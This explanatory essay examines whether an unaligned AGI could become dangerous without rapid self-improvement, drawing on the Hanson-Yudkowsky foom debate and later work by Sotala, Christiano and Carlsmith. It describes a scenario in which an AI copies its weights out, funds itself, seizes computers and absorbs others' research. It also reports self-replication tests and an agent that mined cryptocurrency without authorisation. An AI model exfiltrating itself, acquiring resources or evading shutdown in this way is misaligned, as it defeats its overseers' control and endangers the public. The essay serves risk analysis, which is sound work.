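# Whether the first AGI must improve itself rapidly to be dangerous: unaligned AI that copies itself and gathers others' research

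## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial general intelligence, usually shortened to AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. One skilled person, however hostile, cannot take over the world, so anyone who thinks that the first AGI could be dangerous on its own has to say where the extra power would come from. An old answer, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began defending against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, is that the AGI would improve itself, the improved version would improve itself again, and within weeks it would be too far ahead for anyone to react. The nickname for that event is "foom". A slower route has five steps:

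1. An unaligned AGI exists, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers and users want.
2. It copies itself to computers outside its makers' control.
3. It obtains money and computing power, so that the copies can keep running and make more copies.
4. It takes up what other research teams discover, and so gets better as the whole field gets better.
5. It has established itself in this way before anyone has an aligned AGI ready.

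None of the five steps requires the AI to become far cleverer than everybody else. But the scenario requires all five, and people could interrupt it at several points. A developer might notice the copying, the owners of the computers might cut the copies off, or other teams might stop publishing their work. In the fifth step, an aligned AGI, which would be the most useful ally people could have against an unaligned one, comes too late to prevent the spread.

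### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" work. Salib and Goldstein (2026), who quote the charter, add that the term concerns only what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. They also take an AGI to be at least as agentic as a person, meaning at least as able to pursue goals by acting. The five steps depend on this agency, since a system that only answered questions would have no occasion to copy itself.

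An AI can become unaligned without anyone intending it. Sometimes developers train for a goal that only approximates the one they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. In other cases the training goal is fine, but the system learns a different one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both failures are harmless at this scale, and it is an open question how often a much more capable system would acquire goals worth worrying about.

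To copy itself, an AI would mainly have to copy its weights. Current systems are neural networks, programs made of many connected units, and the weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the system performs well. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a file that costs very little to copy, although the copy needs suitable hardware to run. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models after release.

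"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Foom is a takeoff that is both very fast and local, meaning that one AI pulls away from the rest. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky defines it as taking weeks or hours and resulting in an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around". That AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. If every company's AI improved tenfold in the same month, the takeoff would be extremely fast, but it would not be foom because no single AI would have pulled away from the others.

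Foom would give its winner a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as a position strong enough to let an agent achieve complete world domination. The entry stresses that the advantage is relative. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AGI that could dominate a world with no other AGI might be unable to dominate a world with several.

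### Replication, self-improvement and absorption

An AI can gain power by increasing its number of copies, by improving itself, or by using improvements that other people develop. Discussions of runaway AI often fail to distinguish these, but the five-step scenario makes sense only if they are kept separate.

In a test of self-replication by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, AI models broke into computers, copied themselves there and used the new copies to attack further machines, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Each copy worked but had no abilities that the original lacked. A thousand copies can still do far more than one, because they can divide up a job or try many things at once, but together they may be unable to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

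Replicating also takes more than copying a file. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, breaks the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. An AI that managed everything except obtaining resources would soon run out of machines. Replication by an AI that funds itself and is outside human control is usually called rogue replication.

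An AI could get the money by ordinary means. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found an AI agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. An agent can use digital money to set up a business or pay for services. One attempt at mining is far less than an income that supports thousands of copies, but it is an example of a system seeking resources that nobody had told it to seek.

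Self-improvement makes the copies better. A small, much-discussed example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind released in 2017. It learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in days without studying any human games. Go suits this method because its rules are fixed and a computer can generate as many games as needed. People wrote the program's learning method, and the program never redesigned it.

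Recursive self-improvement would occur if an AI redesigned itself and its successor then did the same. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include chains in which humans still do nearly all of the work.

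Some simple mathematics shows why the chain has attracted so much attention. Suppose that outside engineers improve a system at a steady rate *m*. After a time *t* its ability has risen by *mt*, which is a straight line on a graph. Now suppose that the system does the engineering, and does it faster the abler it becomes. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the ability *y* that the system has already reached:

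*dy/dt = my*, which gives *y = y₀e^(mt)*

This is the curve of compound interest, where *y₀* is the starting ability. It holds only while each gain makes the next one proportionately easier to get. If good ideas become harder to find, growth slows and may stop. The number of copies in rogue replication can follow the same equation, as long as each copy earns enough to pay for others, but the ability of each copy stays the same.

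Recursive self-improvement is therefore distinct from foom, though it could cause it. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, argues that the terms were never synonyms and cites AlphaGo Zero, which quickly surpassed human players in its narrow domain without any recursion.

Absorption also improves the copies, but it uses discoveries made by others. Another commenter on the same essay describes how hobbyists improved variants of LLaMA, a family of Meta models with downloadable weights, by training them on examples generated by GPT-4, then a much stronger system. In this method, called distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a "teacher" model. The hobbyists did not need to know how OpenAI had built GPT-4.

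An escaped AGI might do the same, or it might read a published method and apply it to its own weights. How much it would gain depends on what kind of discoveries the other teams are making. Commenters on the essay disagree about how easily knowledge transfers between language models, and one points out that developers who change a model's basic design generally train the new one from scratch. An AI running on stolen or rented machines would be unlikely to have enough computing power for that. But Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from further training of finished models and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and an AI could apply both kinds of technique to the weights it already had. If it instead abandoned its weights for someone else's better model, it would face the problem of making sure that the new model shared its goals.

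An AI that absorbs other people's research can follow them closely, but unlike an AI that improves itself rapidly (foom), it does not get far ahead of them that way. Any advantage it has must come from something else, such as the number of its copies, its freedom from rules that bind its competitors, or an early start.

### Three senses in which it could matter

Asking whether such an AI would matter could mean asking whether it can do serious harm, whether it can become impossible to remove, or whether it can determine who or what controls the future in the long term. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

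Serious harm requires the least from the AI. It could disrupt a power grid or a payment network and lose its last copy a week later. Even a civilisation-scale catastrophe need not leave the AI in control, or still running. AI already has considerable skill of the relevant kind. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. But people can use AI with the same skills. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about an AI escaping human control. If they are right, the harm an escaped AI does has to be compared with the considerable similar harm people would do anyway.

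Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control when AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly, so the AI need not be impossible to remove. Copies make regaining control harder because, as Euronews explains, shutting down one infected computer achieves little if working copies exist elsewhere. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, who thinks the world is quickly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". But an AI that can't be removed isn't necessarily powerful. It could survive for years on a few neglected machines, with too little computing power to do much, and be roughly as troublesome as an old computer virus.

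Deciding the long-term outcome requires something like a decisive strategic advantage, which more than one AI can share. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes four forms of this advantage. In the unilateral form, one AI agent could take over without help from any other. In the coordination form, a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are in a position to do so. In the other two forms, many AIs each grab power for their own reasons, without cooperating, and humans end up with none. This happens within a short period in one form and adds up over a long period in the other.

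Foom leads most naturally to the unilateral form. It is less clear whether a large population of copies fits that form too. Copies of one model start with the same weights and presumably the same goals, so they may behave as a single agent in many places. But if they are cut off from one another and run under different conditions, they might have to coordinate much as strangers do.

### How many chances people get

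These distinctions bear on how often people can get alignment wrong and still correct it. A common worry is that they have to succeed on the "first critical try". Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when some AI could take over if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the AI wants, because nothing else would stop it. Before then, people can learn from non-catastrophic failures, including failed attempts by AIs to seize power. People sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, but generally because they could practise when less was at stake.

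Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid AI progress would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. If the first AGI went from human level to a decisive advantage in two weeks, its makers would have about two weeks to find out that its goals were wrong, and a slower takeoff would give them longer.

Self-replication complicates this because a developer may find a fault without being able to fix it in every copy. When a badly aligned system runs only in its developer's data centre, the developer can stop it, retrain it and start again. Once copies are running elsewhere, the developer can still retrain its own copies and apply what it learned to the next system, but the outside copies keep their old goals.

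In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI escapes and begins replicating on server farms in one country, and later a second AI, which has had no contact with the first, does the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people have a good chance of dealing with the first AI before the second escapes. If they are only a few days apart, people might have to fight both at once. The longer gap helps only if people can get rid of the first AI in that time. If they can't, they will face both AIs however far apart the escapes are.

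The aligned AGI's late arrival also matters for defense. Carlsmith suggests that defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent AI working on cybersecurity. If people were still building that defender when an unaligned AGI escaped, the escaped AI would have time to spread before they could use it, and it might also learn from research they published in the meantime.

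## 2008 to 2013: the foom debate and the first doubts that foom was needed

Most of the ideas behind the five-step scenario came up, at least in passing, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as a book. The disagreement that matters most here was over whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world put together. Yudkowsky thought it could, but Hanson doubted it because the rest of the world would be copying the project's ideas, selling it supplies and making discoveries of its own.

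### Can one project outgrow everyone else?

In the early chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson's test case is an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to stay closed until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and then described the nearest real example he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he later led a team that did this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes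 thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Better tools also speed up only the part of the work they are used for. If a programmer spends 5% of the working day searching through code, a tool that makes searching instantaneous will make the programmer only about 5% faster, because the other 95% of the work, most of it thinking, takes as long as before.

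Yudkowsky answered that an AI could improve the thinking too. Evolution produced better and better brains, but the process itself hardly changed. Brains then produced better and better science, but people today have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In both cases the part doing the improving stayed almost fixed. An AI that could rewrite the code it thinks with would have no fixed part, so each improvement would help to find the next. Yudkowsky expected one of two results. Either the improvements would help too little to produce further ones, and progress would stop, or they would help enough, and progress would accelerate rapidly. Progress would continue at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of the central posts, he calls this narrow range a "keyhole" and thinks an AI is unlikely to pass through it.

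Some readers of the post were not persuaded. A reader named Phil said that someone who refuses to make quantitative predictions cannot also say that foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, just as astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. Another reader pointed out that no value of *m* in the equation for compound growth, *dy/dt = my*, separates slow from fast. A bank account earning 1% interest follows the same equation, so the argument gives no timescale without an estimate of *m*.

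Hanson also found the timescale hardest to believe. Growth that doubled an AI's ability in an hour would be far faster than anything in earlier trends. He was concerned that such growth would end before other teams could react or close an ordinary lead. If the same rise took two years, a rival six months behind would still be able to compete. Whether the rise is local to one team therefore depends partly on its speed.

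How far the best competitor gets ahead of the others also depends on how easily improvements spread. Hanson argued that the gap tends to be small if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy inputs from one another. It tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if a resource is easy to grab and defend. By these criteria, the world has become safer over time. Today's form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky proposed an addition to the list that bears on self-replication. He argued that many competitors can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

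Yudkowsky also thought that AI improvements would leak less than Hanson supposed. In his post *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he observed that the AI programs of 2008 exchanged almost nothing except raw data and a few algorithms. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form a concept of it, but neither can use the other's concept until somebody builds a common language for them. Translation is harder still if the AIs have different designs. An AI would find it much easier to change its own code than to translate the change for an AI with a different design. AIs clever enough to trade such changes freely would already understand AI theory, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning a takeoff should have started before they existed.

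Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that if AIs have trouble communicating, developers have good reason to make it easier, and that collections of AIs that can share what they learn will do better than isolated ones. New technologies often begin in many incompatible styles and later settle on a few common ones. Hobbyists trained LLaMA variants on GPT-4's answers, and this gives Hanson's side some support because useful ability passed between models from different companies. However, it passed as ordinary text, and the student model still had to learn from it.

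Both positions in the dispute create a problem for the five-step scenario. If Yudkowsky was right that improvements stay with the team that makes them, an escaped AI could not use much of what other teams discover, and the fourth step would fail. If Hanson was right that improvements spread to other teams, the AI could keep up with them, but they could also keep up with it. For the AI to get ahead by gathering others' research, information would have to flow mostly from them to the AI.

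Yudkowsky described such a case in 2008, in a comment on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*. He sorted technologies by how steep their progress is. With smooth progress, nobody can dominate even if competitors keep everything secret. With steeper progress, a leader can pull away through compound growth if it shares nothing, but not if it trades discoveries with the others. With the steepest progress, sharing no longer prevents domination. One competitor may make a single discovery that lets it dominate the world, or it may stop trading discoveries and build up private advantages "while monitoring open progress". Yudkowsky thought AI naturally belonged with the steepest technologies.

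An AI that reads everybody's papers and publishes none is already close to the fourth step, and Yudkowsky's comment does not require it to do all its own research. Hanson was not convinced that AI was so winner-take-all. In his view, people can frame any new technology that way by expecting their rivals to do the same, and he wanted a much stronger argument for thinking that AI differed from every earlier technology. Yudkowsky had given a small table of payoffs in which an unaligned AI gains 10 units by trading and 1,000 by taking over. But the table assumes that the AI already has a decisive lead, so it helps explain why the AI would use that lead but not how it would get it.

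### More computers instead of better ideas

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AGI running on a thousand processors whose self-improvement is almost too slow to matter. It calculates that the changes it has in mind will take another fifty years, so it pauses this work and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky doubted that this would require anything people would recognise as genius. In a legal version, the AI finds paid work for which there is unlimited demand, rents a great deal of computing power, and needs only half of it to pay the bills.

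The new machines don't make the AI any cleverer, but they give it much more to think with. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make its self-improvement only ten times as fast, which would still turn fifty years into five. Every later improvement to the code would also apply to all the new machines, so it would help more than it would have on the original thousand processors. Yudkowsky compared the AI with a pile of uranium. Each atom behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one, but in a large enough pile each fission sets off more than one other, so the reaction sustains itself instead of dying out.

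In that story, copying or renting leads to foom through self-improvement. Yudkowsky did not think extra copies alone would do nearly as well. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, although their combined brains are about as large. A thousand scientists can combine what they know only through words, while a single mind that had read all their papers could connect the ideas directly. For the same reason, he thought an AI would gain more by using new computers to enlarge one mind than by running separate minds on them. Whether an escaped AI could do that depends on its design and on how fast its stolen machines can communicate, and the post discusses neither.

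In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, a reader called Aron made a point closer to the five-step scenario. Aron suggested that computers could become superior to people in every way without any recursive self-improvement, and would then also have unlimited hardware, perfect memory and easy replication. On this view, the world could become unpredictable to humans without foom. Another reader replied that machines better than people could hardly lack the ability to improve machines, since people had used that ability to build them. This makes it likely that a superior AI could contribute to AI research, but it does not show that the contribution would come quickly, or that the AI would need it before it became dangerous.

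### An AI that stops improving early

The 2010 post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* accepts that foom may well happen but considers what to expect if it doesn't. It gives three ways foom could fail to happen within a century or so. Humanity might destroy itself first. Hardware might reach a physical limit that keeps the necessary computing power too expensive. Or software might reach a limit, so that even an AI that perfectly understood its own code and could rewrite it would find that no better version exists.

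An AI that stopped at such a limit might still be dangerous. The post illustrates this with invented numbers, which it says are probably wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a supercomputer performs 10²⁰ operations a second, and the most ambitious task anyone has in mind for a benevolent AI, working out what humanity would want on reflection, takes 10³⁶. An AI that improved itself to 10²⁵ and then got stuck would be nowhere near able to do the task, but it would be 100,000 times faster than when it began. According to the post, this could be enough to take control of cars, satellites and factories, and later of homes and robotic soldiers. If better security kept the AI out of the important machines, it might instead predict human leaders well enough to manipulate them.

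The post gives up the idea that self-improvement must continue almost without limit, but a 100,000-fold improvement is still close to foom. It even allows that a computer might need only modest abilities to improve itself and extend its power in order to take over the world. Its reason is competition between AI "empires". If an AI grows cleverer by absorbing computers and factories, and absorbs more of them as it grows cleverer, the first empire to reach a given size will probably outgrow its rivals until it controls the world.

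Ordinary compound growth would not produce that result. If two empires both grow by 10% a month, one that starts twice as large stays exactly twice as large. For the leader to pull away, its percentage growth has to rise with its size. Suppose, for example, that the rate of growth depends on the square of size:

*dS/dt = kS²*

If one empire begins with 2 units and the other with 1, then by the time the larger has reached 20 units the smaller has only about 1.8, so a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. The post's argument therefore depends on increasing returns to size, but some forces could act the other way. An AI would probably take the easiest computers first and find the remaining ones better defended. A larger empire is also easier to notice, and people or other AIs could combine against it.

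Yudkowsky's point about defending seized computers implies another way for the leader to win. If vulnerable machines are limited in number, an AI that takes most of them leaves few for later AIs, even equally clever ones. An early start would then matter more than rapid improvement. This helps an unaligned AGI only as long as owners cannot clean and repair their machines faster than it takes them, and the post concedes that good enough computer security might keep individual machines under human control. It also accepts that several superintelligences with different values, arriving at nearly the same time, might hold one another in check, but expects the balance to become less stable as each gains control of its own supplies.

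For the fifth step, the post proposes building a less ambitious AI as a temporary guard, in case somebody builds a dangerous AI before anyone has finished a provably aligned one. The guard would be instructed to keep the world roughly as it is, never take more than a fixed amount of any resource, and hunt down AIs that are growing too powerful too quickly. It might be ready sooner than a fully aligned AGI because it would need to understand much less about what people value. But anyone who got its goals slightly wrong would have built a powerful AI that attacks other AIs. The post adds that if there is a ceiling on how powerful any AI can be and the guard is close to it, people might never be able to replace the guard with something better.

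Some readers thought that hardware ownership would decide much of the competition. One estimated that organisations with large computer farms were five to ten years ahead of everyone else in computing power, so they would be the first to use any AI that needed that much. Another said that a company can hide the details of its system but has to build on ideas from the open scientific community. An escaped AI could read those ideas too, though it would have fewer computers than the company.

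### An estimate of the growth rate

By 2013 the question of *m* had an answer of sorts. A calculation made that year starts with an AI whose software has quality *u* and which runs on an amount of hardware *h*. Its ability as a researcher is *u* times *h*. If *r* stands for how easy further improvements are to find, then:

*du/dt = r × h × u*

With the hardware held fixed this is compound growth, and the yearly rate is *r × h*. To find the rate, the calculation supposes that in 2080 an AI becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together, and that they have been at work since 2000. Measured in years of research, the software then has a quality of 80. Since the AI does as much as the whole profession, it adds one more year's worth in its first year. The growth rate is therefore 1/80 a year, slightly more than 1%, and the calculation gives a doubling time of about 58 years. (For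 continuous growth the exact answer is 80 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 55 years.)

This is a very slow takeoff for an AI that begins as the equal of an entire profession. The AGI in the five-step scenario begins as the equal of one skilled person, so it would need a copy for every AI researcher in the world just to reach that starting point. But the estimate is weaker than its precision suggests, because the doubling time is always about 0.69 times the number of years people are assumed to have been doing AI research. Counting from 1950 instead of 2000 would give 90 years. The calculation also takes *r* from the record of human researchers, and Yudkowsky argued that human researchers, who cannot rewrite their own brains, are a poor guide to an AI that can rewrite itself.

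In this model, doubling the hardware makes the AI improve itself twice as fast. Yudkowsky's slow AGI gained 10,000 times its original computing power, which would cut a doubling time of 55 years to two days. But Yudkowsky guessed that this gain might make self-improvement only ten times faster, which would make the doubling time five and a half years. So the same equation gives foom or a takeoff lasting decades, depending on how much more computing power speeds up research. The two-day figure assumes that an AI can divide the search for improvements perfectly among its machines. Research in which each result depends on the last would gain much less from extra hardware.

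The equation also leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find. Suppose the AI makes the best-value improvements first, and group them into batches that each double the quality of its software. After each batch, the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same only if each batch takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles, in which case the doublings eventually come in quick succession, as Yudkowsky expected.

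A factor of exactly two would indeed be a coincidence, but a slow takeoff needs one only if it has to stay slow for ever. If each batch takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, every doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one. After five doublings, when the software is 32 times better, the sixth still takes 59% as long as the first. So a fairly wide range of factors would keep the next few doublings from speeding up much, and these might give people time to react if the first doubling is slow.

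Evidence about the size of software gains was mixed. Compilers are programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions that a processor can run, and a better compiler makes the same program run faster. Between about 1970 and 2001, compiler research made typical programs dealing with whole numbers 3.3 times faster and those dealing with decimals 8.1 times faster. Better chips sped programs up far more over the same period. If an AI's improvements to itself were like improvements to compilers, most of its progress would have to come from hardware.

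The reply is that better compilers are only a small part of better software. A programmer can also write a new program that solves the same problem by a better method. In simulations of electrically conducting fluids, better methods brought gains of around a thousandfold. An AGI could change its methods as well as its compiler, and the first AGI would probably use many recent methods that nobody had had time to refine. This is a good reason to expect larger gains than the compiler figures suggest, but the gains have a limit. A program that already runs at 25% of the greatest possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice.

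Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its announcement, *New report*, says the key question is what returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and whether the process "die[s] out or blow[s] up" when the AI reinvests them. He had offered the same choice between stopping and foom in 2008, but here the outcome depends on a quantity that somebody might measure, and growth could be slow if the returns turn out to be in between.

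### Is the five-step scenario foom?

Yudkowsky's definition of foom has three conditions: the rise in ability is fast, it is local, and it leaves one AI far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* adds a fourth, that the AI's recursive self-improvement causes the rise. The table applies all four conditions to two versions of the five-step scenario. In the first, the AI only copies itself and adopts other people's research. In the second, it also uses its copies to improve itself.

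| Mark of foom | Copying and absorbing research | Copying that funds self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: weeks or less | Copies may spread that fast, but ability rises only as fast as other teams' research | Possible, probably after a slow start |
| Locality: one AI pulls away | No in ability, possibly yes in number of machines | Yes, if others cannot copy the improvements |
| Cause: recursive self-improvement | No | Yes |
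| Final gap: far above everything else | No, unless numbers can make up for ability | Depends on the returns to further research |

The plain version of the scenario, in which an AI copies itself and gathers others' research, clearly does not meet foom's criterion of cause, because the AI's improvements come from that research. Whether it meets the criterion of locality depends on what one measures. The AI improves only as the whole field does, but it could still acquire and keep far more computers than any rival. Yudkowsky's wording seems to exclude this kind of lead, since he requires a smarter AI and not merely one with more machines.

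The size of the gap is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky also measures it by output, as decades of human progress in a short time. Very many copies might manage that on work that divides easily, such as testing drug candidates, but perhaps not on work that requires a single mind to understand the whole problem. So the plain version could look like foom to someone judging by its output in a few fields, even though it had gained no ability in Yudkowsky's sense.

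If copying provides the resources for self-improvement, the scenario may turn into foom. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute (the earlier name of Yudkowsky's institute), argued that once people can build AI by their own efforts, a large population of AIs thinking faster than people could set off a rapid cascade of self-improvement. Salamon thought scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff were comparatively few, though not negligible. Copies would supply the large population of AIs. Some could also earn money for more hardware while others did research, so both *h* and *u* in the equation would grow.

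The equation from 2013 illustrates how this might go. Its AI that matches the whole research profession starts with a software doubling time of 55 years. If its hardware doubles every month, the software takes almost nine months to double once, by which time the AI has more than 450 times its original hardware. The next nine doublings take little more than three months altogether. If the hardware doubles every year instead, the first software doubling takes more than five years and the next nine take about three more. Both cases assume that research divides perfectly among machines and never gets harder, so the later doublings come much faster than they would with diminishing returns.

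The AI might also run out of computers to run its copies. If a lack of computing power had delayed AGI, the first one would probably need some of the largest computers in existence, and few others could run a copy. If software had caused the delay, and suitable computers had been getting cheaper for years, there might be enough of them to run a great many copies. In that case, people who tracked only the AI's intelligence would notice very little in the months before the cascade, even though its use of computers had already grown several hundredfold.

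## 2016 to 2022: small leads, other people's research and large numbers of copies

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about how fast an AI could grow. From 2016 several writers asked instead how much of a lead an AI would need. If a small lead is enough, an AI that never improved itself quickly could still be dangerous. A team's ordinary head start or a large number of copies might provide that lead, as foom does in the older argument.

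### How good an AI would have to be

In 2016 Kaj Sotala, whose research the Foundational Research Institute funded, argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a fast takeoff would be "sufficient, but not necessary" for a decisive strategic advantage. People who assume a fast takeoff don't have to say which abilities matter, because the AI would be vastly better than people at all of them. Without that assumption, they have to say which abilities an AI needs and how good it must be at them. Sotala answered that the AI needs some offensive ability that can overcome people's defenses against it. An AI with such an ability in one field, and moderate skill at production and logistics, might take over without being exceptional at anything else. It would then hardly matter whether self-improvement soon runs into diminishing returns.

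The size of the lead an AI would need depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers usually benefit first from a new technology because bureaucracy and law don't slow them down. A defender also has to stop every attack, since a single success is enough for the attacker. But Schneier adds that society usually wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring it down. And an AI that wanted to rule the world rather than wreck it would have to defend what it had taken, which would give the advantage to anyone attacking it.

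The AI also has to survive after defeating humanity. If it depends on power stations that people run, it cannot safely destroy those people until it can run the stations itself. Copies on rented or stolen computers would eventually need replacement chips as well as electricity, so an escaped AGI would probably have good reason to leave the economy alone for some time. Sotala allows that an AI that expects people to destroy it soon may still attack without knowing whether it can rebuild. A reader of the post pointed out that running infrastructure without people also gets easier as people automate more of it.

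The AI's goals affect how much skill it needs. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might destroy civilisation to remove a threat to the calculation. One whose goal is to make the people now alive happy would have to find a gentler method, which could be much harder.

Sotala's companion post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), describes several ways AIs could gain power suddenly and one in which they gain it gradually, as people hand them more and more of the economy because they are cheaper than human workers. These routes can combine, since an AI that had become powerful gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Sotala was answering critics who say that AI catastrophe requires a long chain of unlikely events. If several different chains end in catastrophe, blocking one of them is not enough to prevent it. This is a fair reply about AI risk in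 general, but it doesn't make any particular chain more likely. An AI that escapes, replicates and absorbs research still has to get through all five steps.

By 2018 Sotala was arguing that an AI could be dangerous with even less of an advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for an AI to cause a global catastrophe, one that kills at least ten million people. An AI could have this advantage without being able to take over.

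An AI might act on this smaller advantage because it feared that another AI would act first. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking over if it acts today and a 40% chance if it prepares for another year, but there is a 60% chance that a rival will ruin the plan by acting first during that year. Waiting then gives it only a 16% chance, so it does better to act today even though it will probably fail. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many unaligned prototypes reason like this, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. People would learn from these failures, but each one might kill millions. Sotala also suggests that an AI could turn against its makers without attempting a takeover, just to be able to act freely and resist takeovers by stronger AIs. The five-step scenario leaves the AI in roughly that position.

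### An AGI among slightly weaker AIs

Sotala's desperate AIs have rivals of similar strength. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that the first AGI would too, because people would build many slightly weaker AIs before it. He expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which summarises the dispute over this prediction, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

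Christiano argued that people can nearly always build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. Investors would make sure that somebody built the worse version. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, and to collect the profits until the stronger one arrived.

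Yudkowsky's reply is in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and of a conversation between the two. He objected that 95% of the technology need not produce 95% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none of these was a slower powered aeroplane. In his old example of the uranium pile, the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 new ones on average, and grows if each causes 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Yudkowsky also doubted that the weaker AIs would add much to economic output, because regulators and bureaucracies would delay their use, whereas a hostile AI would not wait for approval.

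Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor comparison. Evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so a small change could bring a large gain in those abilities. Companies select AIs for usefulness at every stage, so they should leave fewer such gains to be found. Similarly, he thought AI programs had suddenly jumped ahead in games such as Go because few people had spent much on the problem. By the time anyone could build AGI, he expected, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars in research.

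The two had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on. Alexander explains that both views expect everything to grow steadily, but one expects people to suddenly die at the end, so the evidence looks the same for most of that time. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

If he is right about the other two thirds, an unaligned AGI that escaped would be only a little cleverer than the AIs already at work. Some of those AIs would be trying to find weaknesses in their owners' software before it did, and others would be doing many of the jobs by which it might hope to earn money. Computing power would be valuable, so its owners would have a strong reason to watch for unauthorized use. Alexander concludes that no single actor decides the outcome of a slow takeoff, except possibly a few very large ones such as the American and Chinese governments, and a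 lone escaped AI would be much smaller than those.

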